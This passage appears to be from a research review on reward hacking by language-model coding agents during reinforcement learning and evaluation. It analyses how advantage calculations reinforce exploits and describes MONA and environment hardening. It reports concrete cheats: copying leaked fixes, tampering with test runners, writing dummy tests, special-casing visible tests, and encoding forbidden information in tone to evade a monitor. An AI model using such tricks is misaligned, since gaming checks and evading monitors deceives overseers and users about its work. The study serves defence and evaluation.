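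Dividing by the standard deviation causes part of the preference for exploits on hard tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that a group split seven to one has a small standard deviation, so the division inflates its advantages. Liu and colleagues propose a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. The exploit's advantage is then 0.875 when no honest attempt succeeds and 0.375 when four do. The ratio between the two cases falls from 3.4 to 2.3, which weakens the preference but does not remove it.

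*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the general rule for large groups. If p is the success rate on a task, GRPO weights a small improvement in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), while Dr. GRPO weights it by 1. The GRPO weight is 2 when half the attempts succeed, about 10 when 1% do, and grows without limit as p approaches zero. It is just as large on very easy tasks, but there the rare failures get the large negative advantages, and an exploit that succeeds gains little.

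### When the exploit is also shorter

Some training methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives after T steps by γ^T, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.82 after 20 steps and 0.37 after 100. If the four honest successes in the earlier group each took 100 steps and the exploit took 20, discounting raises the exploit's advantage from 0.77 to 2.02 and lowers the advantage of each honest success to 0.31.

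If all eight attempts at an easy task pass, every advantage is zero without discounting. With discounting, if the seven honest attempts are equally long, the shorter exploit gets +2.65 and each honest success gets −0.38. These values hold for almost any discount, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even a tiny difference in reward. A small penalty for each step has the same effect. A time limit of 80 steps would turn the four 100-step successes in the earlier group into failures and return the exploit's advantage to +2.65.

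Even without a reward for speed, GRPO can favor a short exploit because its original training objective averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over the group. Liu and colleagues show that this gives shorter correct answers larger updates and dilutes the penalty on longer wrong ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found a pattern consistent with this in a small Qwen model, whose incorrect responses tended to be longer than its correct ones under this averaging. Both studies concern reasoning models, but the same arithmetic applies to agents. For example, *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an objective that divides by the number of turns in a trajectory and by the length of each response.

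The size of the effect depends on the averaging rule. Suppose only one attempt in a group of eight passes, by using an exploit, and each of the seven failures has five times as many turns and tokens. The table compares how strongly training reinforces each token of the passing attempt with how strongly it would if that attempt were as long as the failures.

| Averaging rule | Effect of being five times shorter |
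|---|---|
| Average within each response, then across the group | 5.0 times the push |
| Average over all tokens in the group | 1.1 times the push |
| Average over all tokens, with advantages calculated over turns | 2.5 times the push |

The second rule, from a GRPO variant called DAPO, nearly removes the benefit of being short. The third, from *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), copies each trajectory's reward to all its turns before calculating the mean and standard deviation. The exploit then accounts for only one turn in 36, so its success looks rarer and its advantage rises to 5.9.

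Training software can introduce a similar distortion. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a system for training agents, turns each coding episode into an average of 2.41 training samples. If the group mean is taken over samples, a long failed episode can count several times. One alternative is to calculate advantages by episode. With only this change, the best validation reward fell from 35.0% to 33.1%, but a version with a further change reached 38.2%.

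None of this favours an exploit that takes longer than honest work. Searching a disk for leaked solutions, or attacking a grader for days, may take more steps than an honest attempt.

### Noise slows the learning of exploits too

Uniform credit also makes any single action harder to learn as episodes get longer. If an exploit is one 50-token command in a trajectory of 20,000 generated tokens, it makes up 0.25% of the tokens that share the credit. The rest of the update changes the probability of other actions, many of them irrelevant, and those changes can take many groups to cancel out. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that a single terminal reward may give "arbitrary and noisy feedback" in long trajectories.

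The experiment by Zhao, Cao and Hu is consistent with this. They trained a model to edit film trailers in four kinds of task. The untrained model took an average of 87 turns on the longest, called Fine Cut, and 15 to 22 on the others. Training with only a final reward raised the Fine Cut score by 0.05 and each of the other scores by at least 0.15. A judge model then rated individual turns by the untrained model. On Fine Cut, 17% were good and 36% were bad, while on the other tasks 43% to 55% were good and at most 12% were bad, so a single score for the whole episode was wrong for more of the turns on Fine Cut. But Fine Cut also requires different skills and has a different scoring rule, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length.

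These were honest tasks, but GRPO treats a rewarded exploit the same way as a rewarded solution. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a model on single-answer maths problems with a loophole in the prompt. The measured reward approached 0.9 within about 50 training steps. On versions of the problems without the loophole, accuracy peaked at about 0.5 and fell to zero by the end of the second pass through the data. They left multi-turn training to future work, so their result shows how quickly a model can learn an exploit when little else in the episode shares the credit.

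Among exploits, noise should slow the rare ones most, because each appearance has to stand out from many unrelated actions. It probably slows honest learning even more, because an honest solution requires the policy to learn many correct steps from the same noisy signal, while an exploit may need only one or two.

### Exploits in recorded training runs

Zhang and colleagues saw their model copy leaked solutions to earn reward during training. The coding agent in *Agent Lightning v1.0* similarly searched the Git history for the reference fix during training, so the team hid the history and restricted the network.

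*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, looks at a wider range of suspicious behaviour. The team had already removed later commits from its training environments and blocked network access for tasks that did not need it. The model, Qwen-Turbo, passed 60.0% of its attempts overall. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred and the pass rate of attempts that included it.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
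|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing a patch with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests' requirements | 3.7% | 47.3% |

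Retrieving a solution was the only behaviour associated with a clearly higher pass rate, but that doesn't mean the terminal reward would discourage most of the others. The pass rates are averages over different tasks, while GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so we can't tell from them which behaviours it would reinforce. If agents tamper mainly when a task is hard, tampering could have a low pass rate overall and still be the most successful approach among attempts at a hard task.

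The Qwen team then filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or badly matched tests, and monitored trajectories for shortcuts. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the model solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The monitor may still miss exploits, and a model penalised for exploits may learn to evade the monitor, as in the experiments by Baker and colleagues.

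A final reward produces little cheating when exploits do not raise the reward. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to two models that had been taught different rules of conduct. After training on deliberately hackable tasks, the models cheated on 52% and 13% of the impossible contest problems from *ImpossibleBench*. After ordinary coding training, the rates were 0.5% and 6.4%, and both models cheated less on impossible repository tasks than they had before training. The large difference between the two models suggests that earlier training also affects how readily a model learns to cheat. Thaman's comparison of two related DeepSeek models also suggests that reinforcement learning contributes to cheating, since the model with more of it exploited the same tasks substantially more often.

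### Rewarding the steps along the way

Some methods that credit individual steps only distribute the terminal reward more precisely, which can reinforce an exploit. An obvious remedy is to judge the steps themselves as well as the result. *AgentOPSD* (2026) describes GiGPO, a method that adds credit for individual steps by comparing trajectories that pass through the same state. Suppose several attempts reach the same point in a repository, and only the one that opens a leaked solution passes. The comparison would then credit the step of opening the file.

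Han and colleagues improve how training handles failed attempts. A stronger model finds the first mistake in each one, and their method penalizes only that mistake and what follows it. But every token in a successful attempt still gets the same advantage, so a successful exploit gets full credit.

Other methods add new rewards for each turn. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) gives turn k of a K-turn trajectory the advantage

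A_{i,k} = A^O_i + Σ_{l=k}^{K−1} A^I_{i,l}

where A^O_i comes from the final outcome and A^I_{i,l} from the reward for turn l. A bad step can now lose credit even when the attempt passes. But the sum also gives each turn credit for the rewards of later turns, so an agent can benefit from an early step that makes later ones easier to score well on.

Rewards for each turn need their own grader, which the policy can exploit. Zhao, Cao and Hu tested this by adding a judge model's scores after each turn of their editing tasks. In one version, the scores kept the same weight throughout training. In another, their weight fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 of a 50-update run.

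| Training | Overall task score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per episode | Episodes cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Final reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Turn rewards with fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Turn rewards phased out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight on the turn rewards, the judge's scores kept rising after update 30 while the quality of the finished work fell. The agent had learned to inspect more footage and reason longer, which the judge scored highly, but it often ran out of budget before submitting anything. Phasing out the turn rewards kept much of the early benefit. The gain was largest on Fine Cut, as expected if long episodes suffer most from noisy credit assignment, although the result covers only 26 test tasks. The later updates used only the final reward, so phasing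 out the judge would leave any exploit of that reward in place.

Rules about procedure have similar weaknesses. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), an agent was required to make repeated attempts to fix and retest its code, but it could meet this requirement by running the same test command several times. The remedy was a separate score that could only subtract reward for such repetition. *ScalePRM* (2025) found related tricks in single-answer reasoning. Depending on the reward formula, models either split simple operations into many correct steps or got a perfect average by putting the whole solution into one step.

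Another safeguard is to reward good procedure only when the result is right. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) do this for a model that uses tools to judge written answers. The model gets no credit for choosing the right tools if its final judgement is wrong. On a coding task, though, an agent that passed by cheating could still earn the rewards for both result and procedure. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) also warns that monitoring a model's intermediate reasoning can lead it to disguise that reasoning.

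### MONA and the limits of one-step approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-step reward hack as one in which at least two steps are necessary for the high reward but none is enough alone. For example, an agent might write weak tests and then bad code that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the weak tests with the reward that the code earns later.

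MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes that link. An ordinary agent learns to choose the action that maximises its immediate reward plus all the rewards it can expect later. A MONA agent instead maximises

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer has to predict this without using what the agent actually goes on to achieve. In the language of the causal influence diagrams described earlier, the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

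Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, then code that passed them but did badly on held-out tests. The MONA model earned less reward in training but wrote better code. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, which they believe affected its learning in subtle ways.

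In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. Changing only the nationality sharply reduced this model's accuracy but had little effect on the MONA model.

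The third setting was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then collect reward for pushing in both. The agent did not do this when training considered only one step at a time, and became more likely to do it as training considered more future steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed the difference from the published data, with hacking rates of 91.5% for ordinary training and 0% for MONA.

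In the first two settings, the models with ordinary training also received a reward after their first step but still learned multi-step hacks, so adding intermediate rewards was not enough. The difference came from stopping later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps, which the turn-by-turn formula above allows.

Even with one-step training, the hack can return if the overseer rewards whatever leads to a good outcome. In one version of the loan experiment, the overseer scored each summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the hidden information improved the fixed copy's decisions.

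An agent trained with MONA will not discover a strategy whose value the overseer cannot foresee, even if the strategy is excellent and honest. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a mistake to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. Good approval may also be hard to automate. When *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one, the best version still showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. The training budget was small, and the paper attributes the drop to too little optimisation.

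MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that fit within one step. In the programming experiment, a model could still special-case the expected outputs when it wrote the code. If each command a coding agent runs is one step, copying a leaked fix takes at least two steps, one to find it and another to write it into the program. MONA would not reward the search because the program later passed, but the overseer will reward it directly if it considers searching the project's history useful. Treating a longer sequence of commands as one step would make the overseer's job less repetitive, but a single step could then contain a complete exploit.

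The language-model experiments with MONA had only two steps per episode, so they do not show how well it would work over hundreds. For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised better monitoring instead. They proposed MONA for future agents whose strategies people might be unable to evaluate.

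## What longer episodes add

Training reinforces an exploit most strongly when honest attempts fail, and honest attempts fail more often on long tasks. Length could also make an already trained agent more likely to cheat within a single episode. A longer task includes more work that no test checks. The agent encounters more failures, which make a shortcut more attractive, and it has more time to find one. If an exploit works early, the agent can use it again.

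These explanations are hard to test separately, because a task that takes more steps is usually also more difficult, larger and less thoroughly checked.

### Chains of linked tasks

Thaman varied length directly by linking tasks into chains of two to seven, in which each task needs the output of the one before. The four families of tasks are investigating logs, building a data pipeline, speeding up a program and reconstructing a damaged dataset. In a three-task chain about server logs, the agent identifies the period when something went wrong, lists the IDs of the relevant requests from that period, and matches each ID to a record in another file. The grader recomputes the output of each step, so an invented file in the right format fails.

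Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks and somewhat more common in chains of up to four. The rate rose sharply to an average of 8.1% at five tasks, then levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven. The increase was steepest for models trained mainly through reinforcement learning to reason at length, such as o3. A longer chain gives a model more chances to use an exploit, but that alone would produce a steady rise rather than a jump followed by a plateau.

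Thaman attributes the jump to the order of the tasks. In the first four steps, an agent can check its own output, for example by counting records or validating a file's format. The fifth step depends on criteria the agent cannot see. The data pipeline has to work on hidden data, and the program has to stay under a memory limit that the grader measures. Going from four steps to five therefore adds both length and the first step the agent can't check, and the experiment does not show which of these matters.

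Some details of the benchmark don't fit Thaman's explanation. In the family about speeding up a program, hidden tests already decide whether the third and fourth steps pass, yet Thaman reports the jump at length five in all four families. Thaman also chained together much smaller tasks, such as validating dates and comparing version numbers, which an agent should be able to check. Exploits followed a similar trend in these chains, although the average at length five was only 2.3%. If steps the agent can't check were the whole explanation, these chains should not have shown the trend.

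The sample is also too small to establish where the rate jumps, let alone why. Each of the 13 models attempted five chains of each length, or 65 chains per length. If each chain counts once, an average of 8.1% represents about five chains with an exploit.

Linking tasks also lets an agent cheat in a new way, by skipping an early step and inventing its output. This was the most common exploit in the chains. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did something similar when it had to prepare data, train a model and evaluate it. It read the checking script, saw that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented results with an empty model file. The submission passed, and only recomputing the results on hidden data exposed the cheating.

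### More code than the tests cover

Zhao and colleagues studied unchecked work on a larger scale in SpecBench, where agents build 30 programs from a specification. They define the *reward hacking gap* as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out tests. A program that passes every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests has a gap of 65 percentage points.

The gap grew with the size of the program, measured by the lines of code in a reference solution. The reported slope is for the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. That gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code (the paper's abstract gives 28). The worst-case gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. But code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

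Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of ways a program's parts can interact. Ten features form 45 possible pairs, and twenty form 190. The number of visible tests did not grow as fast as the programs, as the averages below show. The last column is the average number of lines divided by the average number of visible tests.

| Size of reference program | Tasks | Average lines of code | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
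|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

The largest programs have about nine times as much code as the smallest but almost the same number of visible tests. This fits the idea that longer tasks leave more work unchecked, but it also means the trend could come from thinner testing rather than length itself.

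The researchers added tests of combined features to the visible suite to see whether better coverage would close the gap. The gap for an SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for a C compiler rose by 25, and on several other tasks it barely changed. More tests seem to help when the agent could have built the program properly but had no incentive to, and do little when the work is beyond its ability.

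Inability could also explain much of the original gap. Weaker models, as ranked by the broad knowledge test MMLU, had larger gaps than stronger ones. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, so the difference came from the held-out tests. If the gap mainly measured skill at finding exploits, the stronger models should have had larger gaps.

The researchers' inspection of the programs supports this. Deliberate exploits were rare, and the most common failure was code that handled each feature separately. In one database, the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from joining two tables. Each feature worked alone, so the program passed every visible test, but it failed most queries that combined grouping with joins. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking because the score overstates the program's quality, although they say the agent was not deliberately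 gaming the tests. The trend they report is good evidence that visible tests become less reliable as programs grow, but much weaker evidence that agents cheat more.

### When honest work looks likely to fail

Thaman also made individual tasks harder without changing how agents submitted their work. The hard versions had two to ten times as much data, more decoy files, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks. A successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the standard versions.

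All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the hard versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smallest increases are not statistically significant on their own, but if each model's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would rise only about once in 8,000 experiments.

Thaman argues that agents choose an exploit when it is simpler than the honest solution. In one run, o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain request IDs, which takes about eight tool calls. Instead, it found a file with the answers and copied them, which took two calls. A larger log would make the honest search harder, but copying the answers would take as long as before.

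This is some of the best evidence that longer honest work encourages cheating, because Thaman says the exploit surface stayed the same. But the hard versions also added pressure and made success harder to check, so the extra steps may not explain the result. The exploit surface may also have changed slightly. Thaman's rules for securing the sandbox remove decoy files as information an agent might exploit, but the hard versions add more of them.

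In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) used text games to vary difficulty in a different way. Their agents could also browse a simulated file system, where the researchers had planted ways to cheat, including a file with the answer and a copy of the game's source code with a bug in it. Software recorded each time an agent used one of them.

Researchers made three games harder in five stages and found that cheating rose with difficulty for most models and games. In Tower of Hanoi, they increased the number of disks from three to seven, which makes the game longer by raising the minimum number of moves from 7 to 127. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, they cut the number of guesses from six to two, which makes an honest game shorter. If the general pattern holds for Wordle, a high chance of failure can encourage cheating even when the task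 doesn't get longer.

The researchers use transcripts from Wordle to illustrate the effect. One model, allowed two guesses, read the source code, found that the game filled out short guesses with letters from the secret word, and planned to exploit this. In another game, Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the system files because it had one guess left and judged that it was unlikely to deduce the word. Each combination of model, game and difficulty has only ten runs, so the individual rates are imprecise.

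The same shift from honest work to cheating appears in much longer tasks. Desai and colleagues describe a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing containers, in Rust. After about 25 steps, the model decided the job was infeasible and wrote a build script that would run after the grader had restored the original tests. The script would empty the test files and insert 3,005 dummy tests, because the task required at least 3,000 tests to pass.

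In another run, GPT-5.5 worked on a C compiler for about 513 steps before it gave up on some of the required language features and wrote code to produce the outputs that the visible tests expected. Both agents cheated after honest work came to look hopeless, but the Kubernetes agent reached that point about twenty times sooner, in a benchmark where the median episode has more than 2,000 steps. It seems to have reacted to the amount of work ahead of it. A long task can therefore encourage cheating even early in an episode.

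Long episodes give agents many chances to get stuck. Desai and colleagues found one run with 877 identical tool calls in a row. Under three of the five main scaffolds, the success rate fell steadily as these streaks grew longer, and under Claude Code it fell from 41.9% to 3.2%. This shows that agents that repeat themselves seldom succeed, but it doesn't show that being stuck makes them cheat.

### More time to find an exploit

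Some exploits need a long episode. Desai and colleagues found several attempts that took more than 30 or 40 steps, which a strict step limit would have prevented. The most sophisticated came from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had to extend a program that runs WebAssembly, a low-level code format used in web browsers. After substantial legitimate work, at step 1,505, it planned a validation function that would reject a file only when it detected that a test expected a rejection.

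Even these long exploits were usually shortcuts. The attempts used 5% to 45% of the tokens that honest runs used on the same tasks, so an agent can spend dozens of steps on an exploit and still avoid most of the work.

The overall rates are weaker evidence about the effect of episode length. About one run in ten ended with an exploit in the submitted work, but the share was 26.0% for GPT-5.5, 22.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. These models attempted the same 20 long tasks, so length cannot explain the differences between them. The benchmark has no short versions of its tasks, so its results cannot show whether the rates would have been lower on shorter ones.

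The benchmark's closest thing to a comparison of shorter and longer runs suggests that length alone is not enough to produce more cheating. Desai and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with two scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Terminus 2. The median run used twelve times as many tokens with Codex, but reward hacking accounted for 24% of the model's failures with Codex, compared with 57% (24 of 42) with Terminus 2.

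This result covers only ten of the 20 tasks and relies on a single model to classify the failures. The share of failures due to reward hacking also depends on how often the agent fails for other reasons. Token count is a poor measure of the opportunity to cheat, because most tokens come from the scaffold resending earlier material. Cheating could also have made the runs shorter, since exploits take far fewer tokens than honest work. The comparison is evidence against a simple link between token use and reward hacking, but it doesn't show that shorter runs encourage cheating.

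Zhao and colleagues studied the effect of time differently, by having a search program repeatedly call a coding agent to improve its own earlier work. The gap between visible and held-out test scores persisted as the search went on, and the largest gaps often grew. Some of this growth could come from honest repairs that pass the visible tests without making the features work together.

In one run, Codex clearly exploited the visible tests. It first built a genuine C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Elsewhere in the same search, it used an existing compiler to work out the correct output of each visible test, then stored these outputs in a 2,900-line program that recognised the test files. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search ranked programs by visible score, so it discarded the genuine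 compiler and kept the fake one. A longer search gives an agent more chances to produce such a program, and one is enough if the search always keeps the program with the highest score.

More time does little to help an agent cheat if it does not look for an exploit or cannot find one. Roth and colleagues hid the answer to Wordle in a file at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level the prompt gave the file's location, and at the hardest the file was encrypted and surrounded by decoys. Agents cheated less as the file became harder to find, even though searching did not use up any guesses. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file every time the prompt gave its location and never when they had to look for it.

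Agents don't need extra time to find an exploit in plain view. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, agents often opened the planted solutions early in the run. Extra steps probably matter most when an exploit takes some effort to find but is within the agent's ability.

### Repeating an exploit that worked

An agent that has found an exploit does not have to search for it again. Roth and colleagues tested this with sequences of ten Wordle games, in which the agent remembered everything from the earlier games. They ran 20 sequences each with GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These agents often played several games before they first opened the answer file. After that, they nearly always cheated again. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never cheated in this set-up.

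One early discovery can therefore affect much of a long episode. If an agent first cheats in the fourth of ten games and keeps cheating to the end, it earns undeserved credit in seven of them. A measure that records only whether an episode contains an exploit would count this the same as a single cheat in the last game.

Roth and colleagues call the behaviour "addictive", but memory is a simpler explanation, since an agent that remembers where the answer is can get it with one command. The repetition is also some evidence of intent. An agent might open an unknown file out of curiosity, but when it opens the same file in the next game, it already knows what the file contains.

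The first cheat may not cause the later ones. Suppose half of a model's runs would open the file in every game and the other half never would. The overall cheating rate would be 50%, and the rate after an earlier cheat would be 100%, even though the earlier cheat changed nothing. Many sequences start with honest games, which suggests that discovery does change what an agent does, but the experiment did not control when it happened.

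*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* describes an experiment with that kind of control. The researchers trained a model to exploit its grader, then showed other agents its earlier submissions as examples. These submissions came from different tasks, and all had passed. The table gives the share of each agent's own submissions that used an exploit when the examples came from a model that mainly altered pytest's reports.

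| Agent | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 cheated more after seeing ten examples than after seeing three. The researchers chose the examples, so an existing tendency to cheat cannot explain the difference. A history of successful exploits clearly makes another more likely for some models but has little effect on others. GPT-5.5 hardly ever copied the exploits, so its cheating in the tests by Desai and colleagues, where it had the highest rate of submitted exploits, must have had some other source.

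These agents copied another agent's code rather than drawing on their own experience, so the result may not fully apply to repetition within one episode. They also may not have recognised the exploit, which sits in a configuration file that looks like ordinary test setup. When the exploit in the examples instead ended the test process early, which is harder to mistake for useful code, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in only 15% to 19% of its submissions.

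The researchers also passed submissions along a chain of agents. Each agent learned from the one before, and only the first saw work by the trained cheater. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions gradually diluted the exploits. On tasks the model solved honestly at most half the time, the exploits persisted in several chains, and in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents they became more common. In those chains, justifications for the exploit in the code also became more frequent and more persuasive, and later agents read them as part of their examples.

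## What happens when access is removed

*Hardening* an environment means changing it so that known exploits are unavailable or earn nothing. It can also serve as an experiment on affordances, in which researchers remove one route to reward, keep the task and model the same, and measure how cheating and honest work change.

### Hiding the tests or locking them

Zhong and colleagues restricted access to the tests in their impossible repository tasks, where the tests contradict the written description. By default, agents could read and rewrite the tests. In a second condition, the tests were read-only, and the researchers undid any edits before scoring. In a third, agents could not see the tests at all. The researchers also ran all three conditions on the original, solvable tasks to see how much the restrictions hurt legitimate performance.

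Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, since an agent can't easily special-case or edit a test it has never seen. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from code general enough to pass unexpected tests, which may not be cheating. But hiding the tests also lowered scores on the solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored those scores, so agents were probably using the tests legitimately, to learn details the description left out and to check their work.

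Read-only tests stopped models from editing tests but left special-casing and rigged comparisons available. They worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. Its cheating rate fell, so this model, at least, did not simply switch to another method whenever it couldn't edit them.

Designers can also withhold feedback. Agents could normally submit several times and see which tests had failed. Averaged over all the models, this raised the pass rate on solvable tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. The rise in cheating may be due just as much to the extra submissions giving agents more chances to get an exploit working.

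### Four defences at once

Thaman hardened a benchmark of solvable tasks in four ways and compared it with the ordinary version. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success was 83.2% on the ordinary version and 82.8% on the hardened one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thaman also tested each defence alone.

| Defence | What it changes | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.5% |
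| Randomised outputs | File names vary, or the agent must carry a code unique to the task through its intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Step verification | The grader recomputes intermediate results or requires logs from a supplied tool | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | The agent sees only the inputs for its current step, with no stray metadata or stored answers | 4.1% |
| Hardened boundaries | The grader runs outside the sandbox, rejects malformed submissions and protects its own files | 3.8% |
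| All four | – | 0.8% |

The separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the original 6.5, so some of the defences must block the same exploits. If each defence removed its share independently of the others, the four together would leave a rate of about 1.3%, but the measured rate is lower. This may be because an agent blocked from one exploit sometimes uses another, which makes each defence look weaker alone than it is in combination. The gap is too small to prove this. Thaman did not test pairs of defences or remove one at a time from the full set, so the results can't show which of the four a designer could do without.

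The unchanged success rate is encouraging but less surprising than it sounds, because success would have fallen by only 5.7 points even if every blocked exploit had become a failure. In some cases the agent could do the work without the exploit. In one task, o3 copied request IDs from a leaked file instead of searching a log, but it solved the task honestly when the file was removed.

Two details limit what can be concluded from these figures. The 13 models' main results average 4.6%, well below the 6.5% baseline, so the hardening test may have covered a different mix of tasks. Part of the fall also results from how Thaman counts exploits. Reading an answer file counts, but listing a folder in the hope of finding one does not, so an agent that looks for answers in a clean sandbox can be counted as honest. The lower exploit rate therefore does not establish that the agents had become less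 willing to cheat.

### Exploits that earn nothing

Agents' willingness to cheat is easier to see in SWE-Marathon, the benchmark of very long programming tasks, because Desai and colleagues recorded attempts as well as successes. Agents submitted 132 clear bypasses of the grader, none of which earned them anything, and attempts appeared on 15 of the 20 tasks.

Before release, the team told agents to look for ways to cheat on each candidate task, then patched the 12 exploits the agents found. Other checks run during grading and vary by task. For the Kubernetes rewrite, the grader compares a cryptographic fingerprint of the test runner with that of the original and gives a score of zero if they differ. For a task to write fast GPU code, it supplies new inputs, so stored answers fail. For a decompression task, it removes ordinary decompressors from the system and rejects code that calls the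 existing library.

The hardest exploit to detect was the WebAssembly program that rejected a file only when a test expected a rejection, because it contained no obvious cheating pattern for a scanner to find. The exploit failed because the grader rebuilt the relevant test software from the specification at scoring time, so the answers fitted to the visible tests no longer matched.

Cutting off the network would not have stopped any of the exploit-like runs in the audit, because they all took place entirely inside the container. Six of the tasks already ran offline. But on tasks made from old bugs, Ludwig and colleagues found that cutting off the network sharply reduced successful shortcuts. Designers therefore have to know where the answer or the weakness is before deciding which access to remove.

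Hardening can drive the success rate of known exploits towards zero while agents keep trying. SWE-Marathon had no undefended version, so nobody can say how many of the 132 bypasses would have worked without the defences, or whether agents would have tried more often. Agents have little reason to give up, because the grader runs after they stop and they usually get no sign that an exploit will fail. An evaluation also does not update the model, so any inclination it brought from training remains in the next run. Ludwig and colleagues similarly found that closing the network barely changed how often agents searched for a fix.

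The perfect record covers only exploits that the audit could recognise, and the audit might miss subtle fitting to the visible tests, for example. Desai and colleagues describe their checks as "tripwires, not airtight defences", meant to make a shortcut take at least as much effort as the intended work.

### Cleaning a training environment

Closing a route during training also stops the exploit from being reinforced, because it no longer earns reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi's account of training two large models, describes how one team closed such routes.

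The first step is to remove leaked solutions. While preparing a task, a team may build the project with the correct fix applied, which can leave traces of that fix. Xiaomi's team deletes build logs, grader output, leftover patches and compiled files, and clears caches inside and outside the repository, but keeps the third-party packages the agent needs to rebuild the project offline. It also cuts the Git history at the starting commit, blocks network access to later versions of the code, and tells the model not to retrieve existing solutions.

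Deleting files is not enough to keep an agent from getting the answer. In one recorded case, an agent had to fix a bug in pytest, and nothing in its original container held the answer. The agent used the ordinary package installer to download a newer release of pytest and then read the installed source.

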